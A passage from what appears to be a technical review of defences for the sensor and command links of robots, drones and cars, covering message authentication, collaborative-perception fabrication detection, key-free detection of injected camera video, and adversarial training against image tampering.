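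In a separate test, the researchers made the robot slow to a stop when the detector's confidence that an attack was under way stayed high. Without this response, the robot came within three centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 replays. It never came that close with the response enabled, although in two runs it stopped before the attack began.

The robot used measurements of its own position and speed to stop safely. The researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't alter these measurements or observe the watermark. The simulation also left out the delays in sensing and movement that a real robot would have. Adding a watermark to the commands slightly changes the robot's movement, whereas randomly changing the camera's settings poses a similar challenge without affecting movement.

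## Authenticating and encrypting the link

A watermark reveals false readings only after many steps, and the controller needs a model of the plant to use it. A message authentication code can expose a single altered message as soon as it arrives. It works equally well for pictures, speech and commands, but both ends of the link must share a secret key.

### One protected message

Suppose a ground station tells a drone to climb to 50 metres. A protected message has four parts: the sender's name, a counter, the data and a tag. The ground station computes the tag from the other three parts and the secret key K:

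tag = MAC(K; sender, counter, data).

The drone then makes these checks:

1. It looks up the key for the named sender, recomputes the tag and compares it with the one it received. If they differ, it discards the message.
2. It compares the counter with that of the last message it accepted from this sender. If the new counter is not higher, it discards the message.
3. If the counter is a timestamp, it also compares it with its own clock and discards a message that is too old.
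4. If everything is in order, it stores the new counter and carries out the command.

The drone must check a message's tag before storing its counter. Otherwise, a forged message with a counter far ahead of the current one would make the drone reject every genuine message that followed. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the specification for the drone protocol's optional tags, forbids storing the counter first.

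| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes the data, the sender's name or the counter | The tag doesn't match |
| Resends a recorded message | The tag matches, but the counter is too low |
| Resends a recorded message with a new counter | The tag doesn't match |
| Holds a message beyond the time limit | The timestamp is too old |
| Holds a message for less than the time limit | The drone accepts it |
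| Blocks a message | Nothing arrives, though a later counter shows a gap |

The tag check detects small adversarial perturbations as reliably as large ones. Brightening one pixel by one level changes at least one bit of the frame, and the old tag then almost certainly fails. An attacker without the key can only guess a new tag, with a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of being right for a tag of n bits. A frame that fails the check never reaches the model, so even a perturbation that would have fooled the model doesn't work.

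Harmless changes also make the check fail. Compressing a picture or correcting its colours alters its bits, so the sender should compute the tag after such processing, and the receiver should check it before processing the picture further. On a noisy radio link, a single wrong bit makes the receiver reject the whole message.

Encryption alone need not stop alteration or replay. Many fast ciphers generate a stream of secret bits s and combine it with the data m to give c = m ⊕ s, where ⊕ flips each bit of m for which s has a 1. If someone flips a pattern of bits d in the encrypted message, the receiver decrypts

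(c ⊕ d) ⊕ s = m ⊕ d.

The attacker has changed exactly the bits in d without being able to read the message. A recorded message may also decrypt correctly a second time.

*MAVSec* (Allouch, Cheikhrouhou and colleagues, 2019) added encryption of this kind to MAVLink. It computes an ordinary checksum over the encrypted message, so anyone can change the message and recompute the checksum. The paper recommends message authentication codes against alteration, but *MAVSec* doesn't add one. Authenticated encryption, which encrypts the data and computes a tag in one operation, lets the receiver detect such changes.

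Authentication tags don't prevent an attacker from delaying or blocking messages. How long an attacker can hold a message depends on the receiver's time limit. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a control system for military drones and other unmanned vehicles that allows 400 milliseconds. MAVLink allows a minute, so a message that is 30 seconds late can still pass. A shorter limit requires more closely synchronized clocks. The drone also needs a safe response when blocking stops messages from arriving, and ArduPilot includes one for a lost link.

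### Camera links

The standard CSI-2 camera interface sends images without authentication codes. The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, released security specifications for it in 2024. According to *Signing Right Away*, the sensor and the computer first verify each other's identity and set up a secure session. The sensor then sends authentication codes with the images, either in every packet or in separate packets attached to each frame. One profile provides only authentication, which is enough for a car's images of a public road. The other, for systems with dedicated hardware, also offers optional encryption.

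*Signing Right Away* proposes a similar link, in which each frame carries a tag and a number that the sender uses only once. The tag protects the picture only as far as the main chip and, despite the paper's title, isn't a digital signature that outsiders can verify. An isolated area of the chip checks the picture, converts it to an ordinary image file and signs the file with the device's private key. This signature is meant for photographs that journalists or courts may need to verify later. A car that uses each frame immediately needs only the tag.

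The prototype was too slow for video at 30 frames a second. Tagging one frame of 1,920 × 1,232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles on a reprogrammable chip, so the video would have needed about 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could manage on that chip. The paper concludes that this kind of chip needs dedicated encryption circuits to protect high-resolution video in real time.

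That conclusion is too broad for a test of one design. If each pixel takes 8 to 10 bits, the frame contains roughly 150,000 to 185,000 blocks of 16 bytes, so the prototype spent 54 to 68 cycles on each. Its cipher, AES, has ten rounds in the 128-bit version, so a circuit that completes one round per cycle needs about 11 cycles per block. Such a circuit could keep up with the video at only 50 to 60 million cycles a second. PlaxidityX's concern about the time needed to authenticate video is reasonable for software, but much less so for a camera with a suitable circuit.

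### Networks inside the car

The main difficulty on the CAN bus is space, because a classic CAN message holds only eight bytes of data and a full tag usually takes 16. Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), part of the AUTOSAR software standard that many carmakers use, therefore sends only part of the tag and part of the counter. One of its profiles uses 24 bits for the tag and 8 for the counter, which leaves four bytes for data. The receiver stores the full counter, works out the missing part and uses the complete value to check the tag.

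A random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 17 million attempts, which is rare enough if the receiver also counts failed checks and raises an alarm. SecOC would let the receiver detect overwritten commands like those that slowed the production Toyota, provided the attacker had no key.

Cameras on automotive Ethernet can use MACsec, a standard that gives each packet a number and a 16-byte authentication tag. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes per packet, about 2% of a full-size packet, and encryption is optional. It normally protects one hop at a time. The first switch checks the camera's tag and computes a new one for the next cable, so a hacked switch could alter the picture before computing the new tag.

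A hacked computer on the network still has a valid key for its own cable. In a network like the one PlaxidityX tested, the switch would therefore have to reject camera video that arrives from any device other than the camera. A tag that the camera computes and the driving computer checks would protect the whole path between them. Carmakers have to choose and configure these protections, because neither CAN nor Ethernet includes them by default.

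### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to apply for approval of each vehicle type's cyber security (consolidated text, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that include forged messages, man-in-the-middle attacks and replay. To counter these threats, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives.

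Manufacturers must apply the annex's measures that are relevant to the risks found in their own assessment. If a measure is irrelevant or insufficient, they must use another appropriate one. For vehicle types first approved before July 2024, an amendment reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, also lets them substitute another measure if the listed one is not technically feasible.

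The annex doesn't prescribe an algorithm or a tag length. SAE International's *UN R155* (2023) records a dispute over how much freedom this leaves. SAE told a UN working party that cryptographic authentication may be a good solution to forged messages, but warned that one interpretation of the annex could restrict vehicle design.

The annex's examples of forged messages include signals from other vehicles and from navigation satellites. However, approval does not show that every sensor link carries an authentication tag. Kühr and colleagues rated the risk of an attack on the connection between a car's camera and its computer as low, and a manufacturer that reached the same conclusion could have a car approved with that cable unprotected.

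The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers with an electronic control unit and some automated quads, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. It does not cover drones or factory robots. A draft amendment to clarify the regulation's scope is due for a vote in March 2027.

### Robots and drones

ROS 2's optional security gives each program a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may publish or read. Programs use the certificates to verify each other and agree on keys, then protect their messages with authenticated encryption or with authentication tags alone. Even with security turned on, the default mode lets a program with missing security files start without protection. A stricter mode prevents it from starting. The operator has to create and distribute keys and permissions for every program. This takes more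 work than installing one shared password, but it limits what each program can do.

MAVLink 2 uses a simpler method. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message: one to identify the link, six for a timestamp and six for the tag. The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message. The tag is

first 48 bits of SHA-256(key, header, data, checksum, link, timestamp),

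where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Cutting the hash short also closes a loophole, because someone who saw all 256 bits could compute a valid hash for a longer message without knowing the key. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* describes the method as HMAC, which avoids the loophole by hashing twice, but MAVLink's specification uses a single hash. Guessing a 48-bit tag would take about 280 trillion attempts on average.

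On PX4, signing is off until someone installs a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that anyone who can reach an unprotected drone can install the first key and lock out the owner, so the owner should install it over a trusted connection such as USB before using an open link. The guide also notes that nobody has audited PX4's signing code, although the protocol was audited at the draft stage.

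Once a key is in place, PX4 rejects unsigned messages on all links, except for a few types listed in PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. One exception is the regular signal that a device is still connected, so an attacker can still forge it. PX4 doesn't replace keys automatically or let them be changed while the drone is armed, and recovering from a lost key requires physical access.

Replay protection can fail after a restart. Owners usually switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so PX4 often has no recent timestamp stored. Until the drone has the correct time, it may be unable to recognise that a message is an old recording.

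Few operators seem to use signing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) attributes this to limited hardware and performance. The lack of signing leaves many vehicles exposed, since ArduPilot alone runs on more than a million, according to Konapalli and colleagues.

Published measurements suggest that encryption adds little computation. When Allouch and colleagues encrypted MAVLink messages with the cipher ChaCha20, the number of messages sent, memory use and processor load stayed close to unencrypted levels. An older cipher, RC4, used the most memory and processor time. The researchers simulated the drone on a desktop-class processor, so the results are more useful for comparing ciphers than for predicting the load on a real drone.

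Encryption adds too little delay for a pilot to notice, even on a slow chip. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) tested a small 240 MHz processor, which took 1.6 milliseconds to encrypt and authenticate 256 bytes and 3.5 milliseconds to verify a public-key signature. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) gives 2 to 5 milliseconds as the typical delay between a ground station and a drone.

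Setting up a connection can take much longer. Rebolo and colleagues cite a scheme in which authentication between a drone and a ground station took about 213 milliseconds. That is acceptable once per flight, but the delay adds up if control often passes between stations.

The extra bytes also add delay on slow radios. MAVLink radios run at 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second. At the lowest rate, MAVLink's 13-byte shared-key signature takes 5.4 milliseconds to send, while a 64-byte public-key signature would take about 27 milliseconds. At the highest rate, the MAVLink signature takes 0.4 milliseconds. Shared keys are therefore attractive on these links, even though they are harder to manage safely.

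Operators can also protect the connection beneath MAVLink, for example with a virtual private network. Authenticated encryption at this level protects every message, including those that PX4 accepts unsigned. Common drone radios also offer AES encryption, but all radios in a network share one fixed key.

### False data with a valid tag

Authentication can't detect data that were already wrong when the sender computed the tag, such as Shen and colleagues' false robot readings or a model's mistake in a provider-signed answer. *Signing Right Away* points out that a phone may sign fake video as genuine if someone substitutes it for the camera's output. Tagging the picture at the sensor prevents this substitution, but not physical spoofing.

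An attacker who controls an endpoint can use its keys. Under MAVLink's shared-key system, any device with the key can sign messages as any other device, so a hacked camera on a drone could send commands that appear to come from the ground station. Keys can also leak without a remote hack. The security firm ElcomSoft extracted the signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which defeated the manufacturers' systems for authenticating photographs.

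Rebolo and colleagues limit the damage by separating a device's identity from its permissions. Each device has its own certificate. For each direction of each link, the commander signs a separate credential that names the two devices, lists the permitted operations and sets an expiry time. A captured ground station can then do only what its credential allows, and only until the credential expires or the commander revokes it. An attacker who delays the revocation notice can keep the credential in use for longer.

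### Fabricated data in shared perception

The hardest case for authentication is a legitimate participant who sends false data. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. They may share raw lidar points, features a neural network has extracted from those points, or lists of detected objects.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied an attacker who controls one of these vehicles. The attacker fabricates data before the vehicle authenticates and sends it, so the attacker doesn't need to break the encryption or intercept a message. In tests with data recorded by real cars, the fabricated data made driving software stop for a nonexistent vehicle in one scenario and led to a reported collision with a hidden vehicle in another.

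Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection, compares what different vehicles can see. Each vehicle divides the road around it into occupied, free and unknown areas and shares the resulting map. It also sends the motion of each object, so that the others can adjust for small differences in timing. If Oᵢ is the area that vehicle i reports as occupied and Fⱼ the area that vehicle j reports as free, any overlap

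Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ

means that at least one of them is wrong. The receiving vehicle ignores very small overlaps, trusts its own map and marks the other disputed areas as unknown.

An attacker can pass this first check by sending a map that agrees with the others. A second check therefore compares the combined map with the objects the vehicle detected from all the shared data. A detected object in a free area may be fake, and an occupied area without a detected object may contain one the attacker has hidden.

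| Fabrication | Attack success | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object added to lidar points | 86.0% | 83.8% | 2.0% |
| Object removed from lidar points | 87.3% | 81.2% | 5.6% |
| Object added to features | 90.0% | 83.4% | 2.0% |
| Object removed from features | 99.3% | 83.6% | 2.2% |

The paper's headline detection rate of 91.5% is higher than any of the four rates in the table. It probably leaves out failed attacks, because dividing total detections by total successful attacks gives 91.6%. The average false-positive rate is about 3%, as the paper reports.

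Each map is about 10 kilobytes, and the whole process takes 92 milliseconds, just within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. The defence works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the disputed area. In the simulated traffic, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. On an emptier road, there may be no second view. Even when the vehicles detect a conflict, they may be unable to tell who is lying if attackers are in the majority.

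Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, showed that this and other existing defences detected fewer than 13% of subtler fabrications. In closed-loop simulation, one type of fabrication caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Their new defence looks for anomalies around individual objects that affect the vehicle's next move, because a small anomaly can disappear in an average over the whole scene. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, a vehicle that checks several times a second would respond to many false alarms unless it required further evidence before braking or ignoring its neighbours' data.

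Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop the assumption that a vehicle can trust its own data, which an attacker may have spoofed or intercepted. They use the previous frame as the reference instead. They calculate the similarity between two frames by dividing the number of matching objects by the number of distinct objects across both frames. If each frame contains ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or about 0.82. Similarity averaged around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

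When the similarity drops, the vehicle splits all the participants, including itself, into two groups and tests each group's combined data against the previous frame. A random group leaves out any one attacker with probability ½, so it leaves out all k attackers with probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. If a share η of the tests pass, the estimated number of attackers is

k ≈ log₂(1/η).

For example, if a quarter of the tests pass, there are probably two attackers. The main suspects are vehicles that never appear in a passing group, and the system excludes them. It needed only about 2.5 tests per frame on average and restored detection precision to 79.4–86.9% of its pre-attack level.

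The method assumes that the first frame is genuine. It also relies on attacks that change the scene abruptly, so its results don't show that it would catch the subtler fabrications that Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested.

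## Detecting altered video without shared keys

A car whose camera can't compute authentication tags can still detect altered video by comparing each frame with the previous one. Cooperating vehicles can use the same method to find one among them that sends false data. Peri and Wool looked for defences that need no key and leave the camera and the driving software unchanged. An owner could add these defences to an existing car by connecting a separate device to its network.

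Researchers have tried two approaches to detecting altered video without shared keys. A passive detector looks for irregularities in the video as it arrives. An active defence changes one of the camera's settings at random and checks that the change shows up in the video.

### Irregular frame numbers, colours and motion

Like the timing fingerprints suggested for the small research cars, passive detection relies on an attack leaving traces. Peri and Wool built seven detectors. Four of them read the information sent along with each frame, and check that

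- the image size and colour format are the usual ones,
- the frame number follows from the previous one,
- the timestamp is later than the previous one by the right amount, and
- the timestamps advance at the same rate as an independent clock.

The other three compare the picture itself with the previous frame. One averages the squared difference in brightness over all N pixels,

(1/N) Σ (Iₜ[p] − Iₜ₋₁[p])²,

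and raises an alarm if the result is too small, because two real frames are never quite identical. This catches an attacker who sends the same picture over and over.

Another detector compares colours. It sorts the pixels into 3,000 bins by hue and saturation, ignoring brightness so that a change in the light matters less. If h(k) is the share of pixels in bin k, the distance between two frames is

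d = √(1 − Σₖ √(hₜ₋₁(k) hₜ(k))).

The distance is 0 if both frames have the same mix of colours and 1 if they have no colours in common, and a large distance raises an alarm. The last detector follows corners and other distinctive points from one frame to the next and raises an alarm if it can't find them again or they match badly.

In a demonstration on the test car, the attack tool stopped the camera and repeatedly sent one picture of a stop sign. The identical-frame detector and the detector with the independent clock raised an alarm throughout the attack. The colour, motion and timestamp detectors responded only when the fake video began and ended. The frame-number detector missed the beginning, and it also raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet. The format detector did not raise an alarm.

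Peri and Wool tested the colour and motion detectors on 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from their own car and 100,000 pairs from BDD100k, a public collection of driving videos. They scored each pair as recorded, then injected a stop sign or a red light into the second frame and scored the pair again.

| What the attacker injects | Colour detector | Motion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Good | Good |
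| Stripe | Acceptable | Very poor |
| Patch | Near chance on BDD100k, better on their own data for stop signs | Near chance on BDD100k |

The best result came from the colour detector, which made no mistakes on a full-frame stop sign in the researchers' own data with any alarm threshold from 0.35 to 0.45. The red light was harder to detect. To miss fewer than 1% of the fake frames, a detector had to flag more than 5% of the genuine ones, which at 20 frames a second is about one false alarm every second.

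Patches are much harder to detect because they change only part of the frame, which limits the distance d. If an attacker changes a share s of the pixels and the rest of the picture stays the same, d can't exceed √s. A stripe of 135 rows covers 11% of the frame, so it can raise d to at most 0.33, which is below the thresholds that worked well for full frames. A patch covering 1% can raise it to at most 0.1. A lower threshold would catch more of these changes, but it could also flag ordinary driving, which changes the colours from one frame to the next.

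Peri and Wool's own recordings were probably an easier test than BDD100k, because they show the streets around one university in spring daylight, while BDD100k's videos cover many places at different times of day. Ten thousand pairs is only about eight minutes of video at 20 frames a second, too little to establish how often a car would brake or warn its driver for no reason. Peri and Wool conclude that slightly more sophisticated attackers can evade the passive detectors.

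### Learning what normal traffic looks like

A defender can train a neural network to find warning signs in the network traffic instead of choosing them by hand. A detector from 2021 used a convolutional network to classify each video packet on automotive Ethernet as genuine or injected. It learned from labelled examples of attacks, which a carmaker won't have for an attack nobody has seen yet.

Kim and Jeong (2026), in *X-SPUR*, trained a detector on normal traffic alone. They write out the contents of each packet as text and train a language model to predict what comes next, using the time between packets as a further clue. The surprisal of a token is

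−log P(token, given everything before it),

so it is high for anything the model didn't expect. For each group of ten packets, the detector averages only the most surprising 3% or 5% of the tokens, because an attack may disturb just a few of them. It compares the result with the normal level for that type of traffic and smooths it over 63 overlapping groups.

On recordings from a laboratory network, the detector missed at most 0.14% of the groups in four types of attack, such as message floods, but 15.8% of those with injected video frames. AERO, an older detector that uses features chosen by experts, missed only 2.4% of the latter. The injected frames are valid video, and the few values that reveal them are hard to predict even in normal traffic.

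Smoothing helps a great deal with this attack, since without it the detector missed 97% of the groups. But smoothing requires waiting for later packets, which took a median of 466 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 6.5 metres in that time.

False alarms are a problem here too. The detector wrongly flagged 0.81% of the normal groups, and because the network produced nearly 2,000 groups a second, that averages more than ten false alarms a second, although most came from two video streams. Kim and Jeong also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best results on the test data, which a carmaker can't do in advance.

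The new detector may be no better than AERO on this network. Its headline overall AUC was 99.87%, slightly above AERO's 99.69% (guessing would score 50%). However, five repeat runs with different random starting points averaged 99.39%, and none reached 99.87%.

The detector did much better on data from a production electric car. Kim and Jeong trained a new copy on that car's normal traffic, and it missed only 0.03% of the groups in which someone had replaced the rear-view camera's video. This is encouraging because the attack closely resembles PlaxidityX's bench test. However, the result comes from five recordings from one model of car, and the laboratory results show that another way of injecting video can be much harder to detect.

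The language model is also large for a car's computer. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, it could process 228 groups a second, about a ninth of what the laboratory network produced. Checking only one group in every 12 packets and shortening the inputs let the computer keep up, and lowered the AUC only to 99.62%.

### A random width for every frame

A passive detector relies on assumptions about what a fake will look like. Peri and Wool's active defence instead gives the camera an instruction that the attacker can't predict, much as a watermark adds a secret signal to a controller's commands. Before each frame, the defender's device instructs the camera to use a randomly chosen width. When the frame arrives, the device checks that its width matches.

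With b random bits per frame there are 2ᵇ possible widths,

W = W_max − 2k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1.

The picture's width changes in steps of two pixels because the sensor's colour filters repeat every two pixels. The test car's camera has a maximum width of 1,936 pixels, so three bits give eight widths from 1,922 to 1,936. The picture never loses more than 14 columns, less than 1% of its width, and Peri and Wool found the changes practically unnoticeable on a screen.

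A full fake frame includes its own width. If the attacker prepared the frame at 1,936 pixels and the device asked for 1,930, the device marks it as invalid. The camera sometimes applies a new width one frame late, so the device accepts either of the last two widths it requested.

Inserting stripes or patches raises no alarm because it doesn't change the announced width, but the inserted image is distorted if the attacker guesses that width wrong. The camera sends its pixels row by row, and the receiver divides them into rows of the announced width. If the inserted rows are two pixels too long, each one starts two pixels further along than the row above it. Over a stripe of 135 rows, the error grows to 270 pixels, and the stop sign becomes a diagonal smear. Its colours can also change, because the receiver works out each pixel's colour from its position, and one distorted sign turned green.

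MobileNet, the network that stood in for the car's sign recognition, rarely recognised a sign inserted at the wrong width. Most of those it did recognise were off by only two pixels, the smallest possible error. The garbled patch still covers part of the real scene, though, and the driving software receives no warning that the area is unreliable.

### How long an attacker would have to wait

An inserted patch has the right width with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so it fails with probability

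1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

The device flags a full frame only if its width differs from both of the last two requests, which has probability

(1 − 2⁻ᵇ)².

| Random bits per frame | Patch fails, in theory | Full frame detected, in theory | Full frame detected on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 77% | 73% |

These percentages look modest for a security check because they apply to one frame. To stop the car, an attacker needs the software to see the sign in many frames in a row, and a failure in any one of them breaks the run.

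Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and E(r) the average number of attempts needed for r successes in a row. The attacker must first get r − 1 in a row, which takes E(r − 1) attempts, and then try once more. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and everything starts again, so

E(r) = E(r − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(r).

Solving this for E(r) gives E(r) = (E(r − 1) + 1)/p. Starting from E(0) = 0, the result is

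E(r) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ.

For patches, p = 2⁻ᵇ. At 20 frames a second, a sign that stays visible for a quarter of a second appears in five frames, so it needs r = 5.

| Random bits per frame | Average number of frames | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 | 3.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 | 68 seconds |
| 3 | 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,448 | 31 minutes |

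Stopping the car takes at least 52 consecutive frames, so a quarter of a second is far too short. Even with one random bit, the average wait for a run that long is about 14 million years.

The wait for full frames is much shorter. Peri and Wool treat each attempt as independent, which is reasonable for patches, but each requested width affects two successive checks of full frames. One chance match therefore lets two fake frames through. An attacker who kept sending full frames against one random bit would get 52 past the check in about five hours on average, compared with about a week under the formula for independent attempts. A second bit raises the average wait to some 13,000 years, which easily justifies the four extra columns it needs.

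An attacker would still find it hard to go unnoticed for five hours, because the device would flag about a quarter of the fake frames during that time. Whether those alarms protect the car depends on how it responds to them, which Peri and Wool don't specify. They also don't report how often the device flagged genuine frames.

### The road test

Peri and Wool recorded 26,232 frames while driving the test car in May and June 2024, in the city and on motorways, by day and by night. They injected full frames during the drives. They added the stripes and patches to the recordings afterwards, using 204 pictures of stop signs from around the world.

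Against three random bits, the attack's longest run of undetected full frames was equivalent to 0.2 seconds, with a probability of about 0.2%. For stripes and patches, the longest run in which MobileNet recognised the sign was equivalent to 0.15 seconds, with a probability of 0.19% for stripes and 0.85% for patches. Stopping a vehicle takes about 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long.

The device detected fewer full frames than the theory predicts at every setting. With one random bit, the measured detection rate was only two-thirds of the predicted one, though Peri and Wool describe the agreement as close. The requests may sometimes have taken effect later than the device allowed for, which would have given a fake frame more than two chances to match. The results varied little between day and night or between city and motorway, as expected, since the check doesn't depend on what the picture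 shows.

The frame rate is a more important uncertainty. The camera ran at five frames a second during the test, and Peri and Wool converted the results to 20. The longest run of full frames, four in a row, therefore lasted 0.8 seconds in the test. The conversion assumes that the camera can change its width as quickly at the higher rate. A one-frame delay at five frames a second lasts 0.2 seconds, or four frames at 20. If the device had to accept the last five widths instead of two, the theoretical detection rate with three bits would fall from 77% to (7/8)⁵, or 51%. Settling this would require a test at full speed.

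A sign that appears for 0.2 seconds may still be harmful, as the Tesla that braked for a billboard showed. The defence makes it very unlikely that an attacker could bring a car to a controlled stop, but the road test can't rule out brief unnecessary braking.

### Two assumptions about the attacker

The calculations assume, like Peri and Wool's attacks, that the attacker has too little time to alter the current frame in transit. This is plausible if the attacker has hacked another computer on the car's network, but less plausible if they have physical access to the camera cable, since the device that Wu and colleagues attached to a USB camera altered every picture as it passed through.

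The other assumption is that the attacker has no access to the channel that carries commands to the camera. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who can read the width requests can defeat the defence. Their own full-frame attack also casts some doubt on the assumption, because it begins by sending the camera a command to stop, and a network that lets an attacker send commands may well let them read the defender's.

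Encrypting these short commands would keep the widths secret with little overhead, but the camera would then need a key, which the defence was meant to avoid. Still, a camera too slow to authenticate millions of bytes per frame might be able to decrypt a few. Peri and Wool agree that a fully authenticated connection would protect more, but consider it much more complex to introduce.

The tests used uncompressed video from one type of camera. Compressed video doesn't arrive as a simple sequence of rows, so an inserted patch might not distort in the same way. Peri and Wool leave this to later work. They suggest a defender could also vary the exposure time or the image format. Varying the height would make inserted full frames easier to detect but give no extra protection against patches. A change in exposure affects the whole picture but is harder to verify than a change in width, because the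 light in the street changes too.

These checks, like other protections for the link, don't stop physical spoofing.

### Hardening the model

All these defences try to find altered video before the model uses it. Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to alterations. Kühr and colleagues found that many defences for camera systems adjust the model or its inputs but do not address the earlier steps between lens and software, including the link.

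The usual method is adversarial training, which teaches a model to label deliberately perturbed images correctly. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) tested this method against an attacker who intercepts images that people upload to a website. The attack was simulated by perturbing stored images, without intercepting a real connection.

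They also took advantage of the fact that the sender has the picture first. Before sending it, the sender's software makes its own small change, chosen to make the picture harder to attack. If x is the original, the software looks for a nearby picture z that minimises

the largest error an attacker can cause with any z̃ such that ‖z̃ − z‖ ≤ ε,

while keeping ‖z − x‖ ≤ δ. In other words, it moves the picture away from the boundary where the model would change its answer. In the main test on CIFAR10, the small photographs described earlier, the sender and the attacker could each change a pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

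| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training, picture adjusted before sending | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Model trained for adjusted pictures, picture adjusted before sending | 88.5% | 82.9% |

Adversarial training alone left the model wrong about nearly half the pictures. Adjusting the pictures first recovered most of the loss. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, a weaker attack reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy from 56.2% to 27.5%, and adjusting the pictures raised it to 47.1%.

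These figures are for an attacker who knows the model but doesn't know that the sender has adjusted the picture. Moon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the adjustment, and on this measure of size the attack had no effect. That result depends on the experiment's rule that an attack failed if the altered picture differed too much from the original, which the attacker had never seen. Nobody enforces such a rule on a real link, so the figures in the table are a better guide.

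The method would be hard to use on a car's camera. To adjust one picture, the software has to simulate an attack at every step of its search, which requires a copy of the model. Even a ten-round attack took far too long per frame on the small research car. A camera with enough computing power for this could instead add an authentication tag, which takes far less computation.

Input filtering cleans each picture just before the model receives it and leaves the model unchanged. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes such a filter, which developers can use for a new task without retraining it. The paper compares the filter with JPEG compression and other filters, and tests it against attacks that include one designed to bypass such defences. The tests used standard photograph datasets, not intercepted video. Like audio compression, a filter can only help if the attack depends on detail that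 the filter removes.

Neither method can stop an attacker who replaces the whole frame. Adversarial training aims to keep the model's answer the same for every x̂ within a distance ε of the genuine picture x. A frame from another street is much farther than ε from x, so the training gives no guarantee for it. Peri and Wool's injected stop sign also doesn't depend on a mistake by the model, and a more accurate model would recognise the sign more reliably. The camera did not take that picture at that moment, but the pixels alone may hold no evidence of this.
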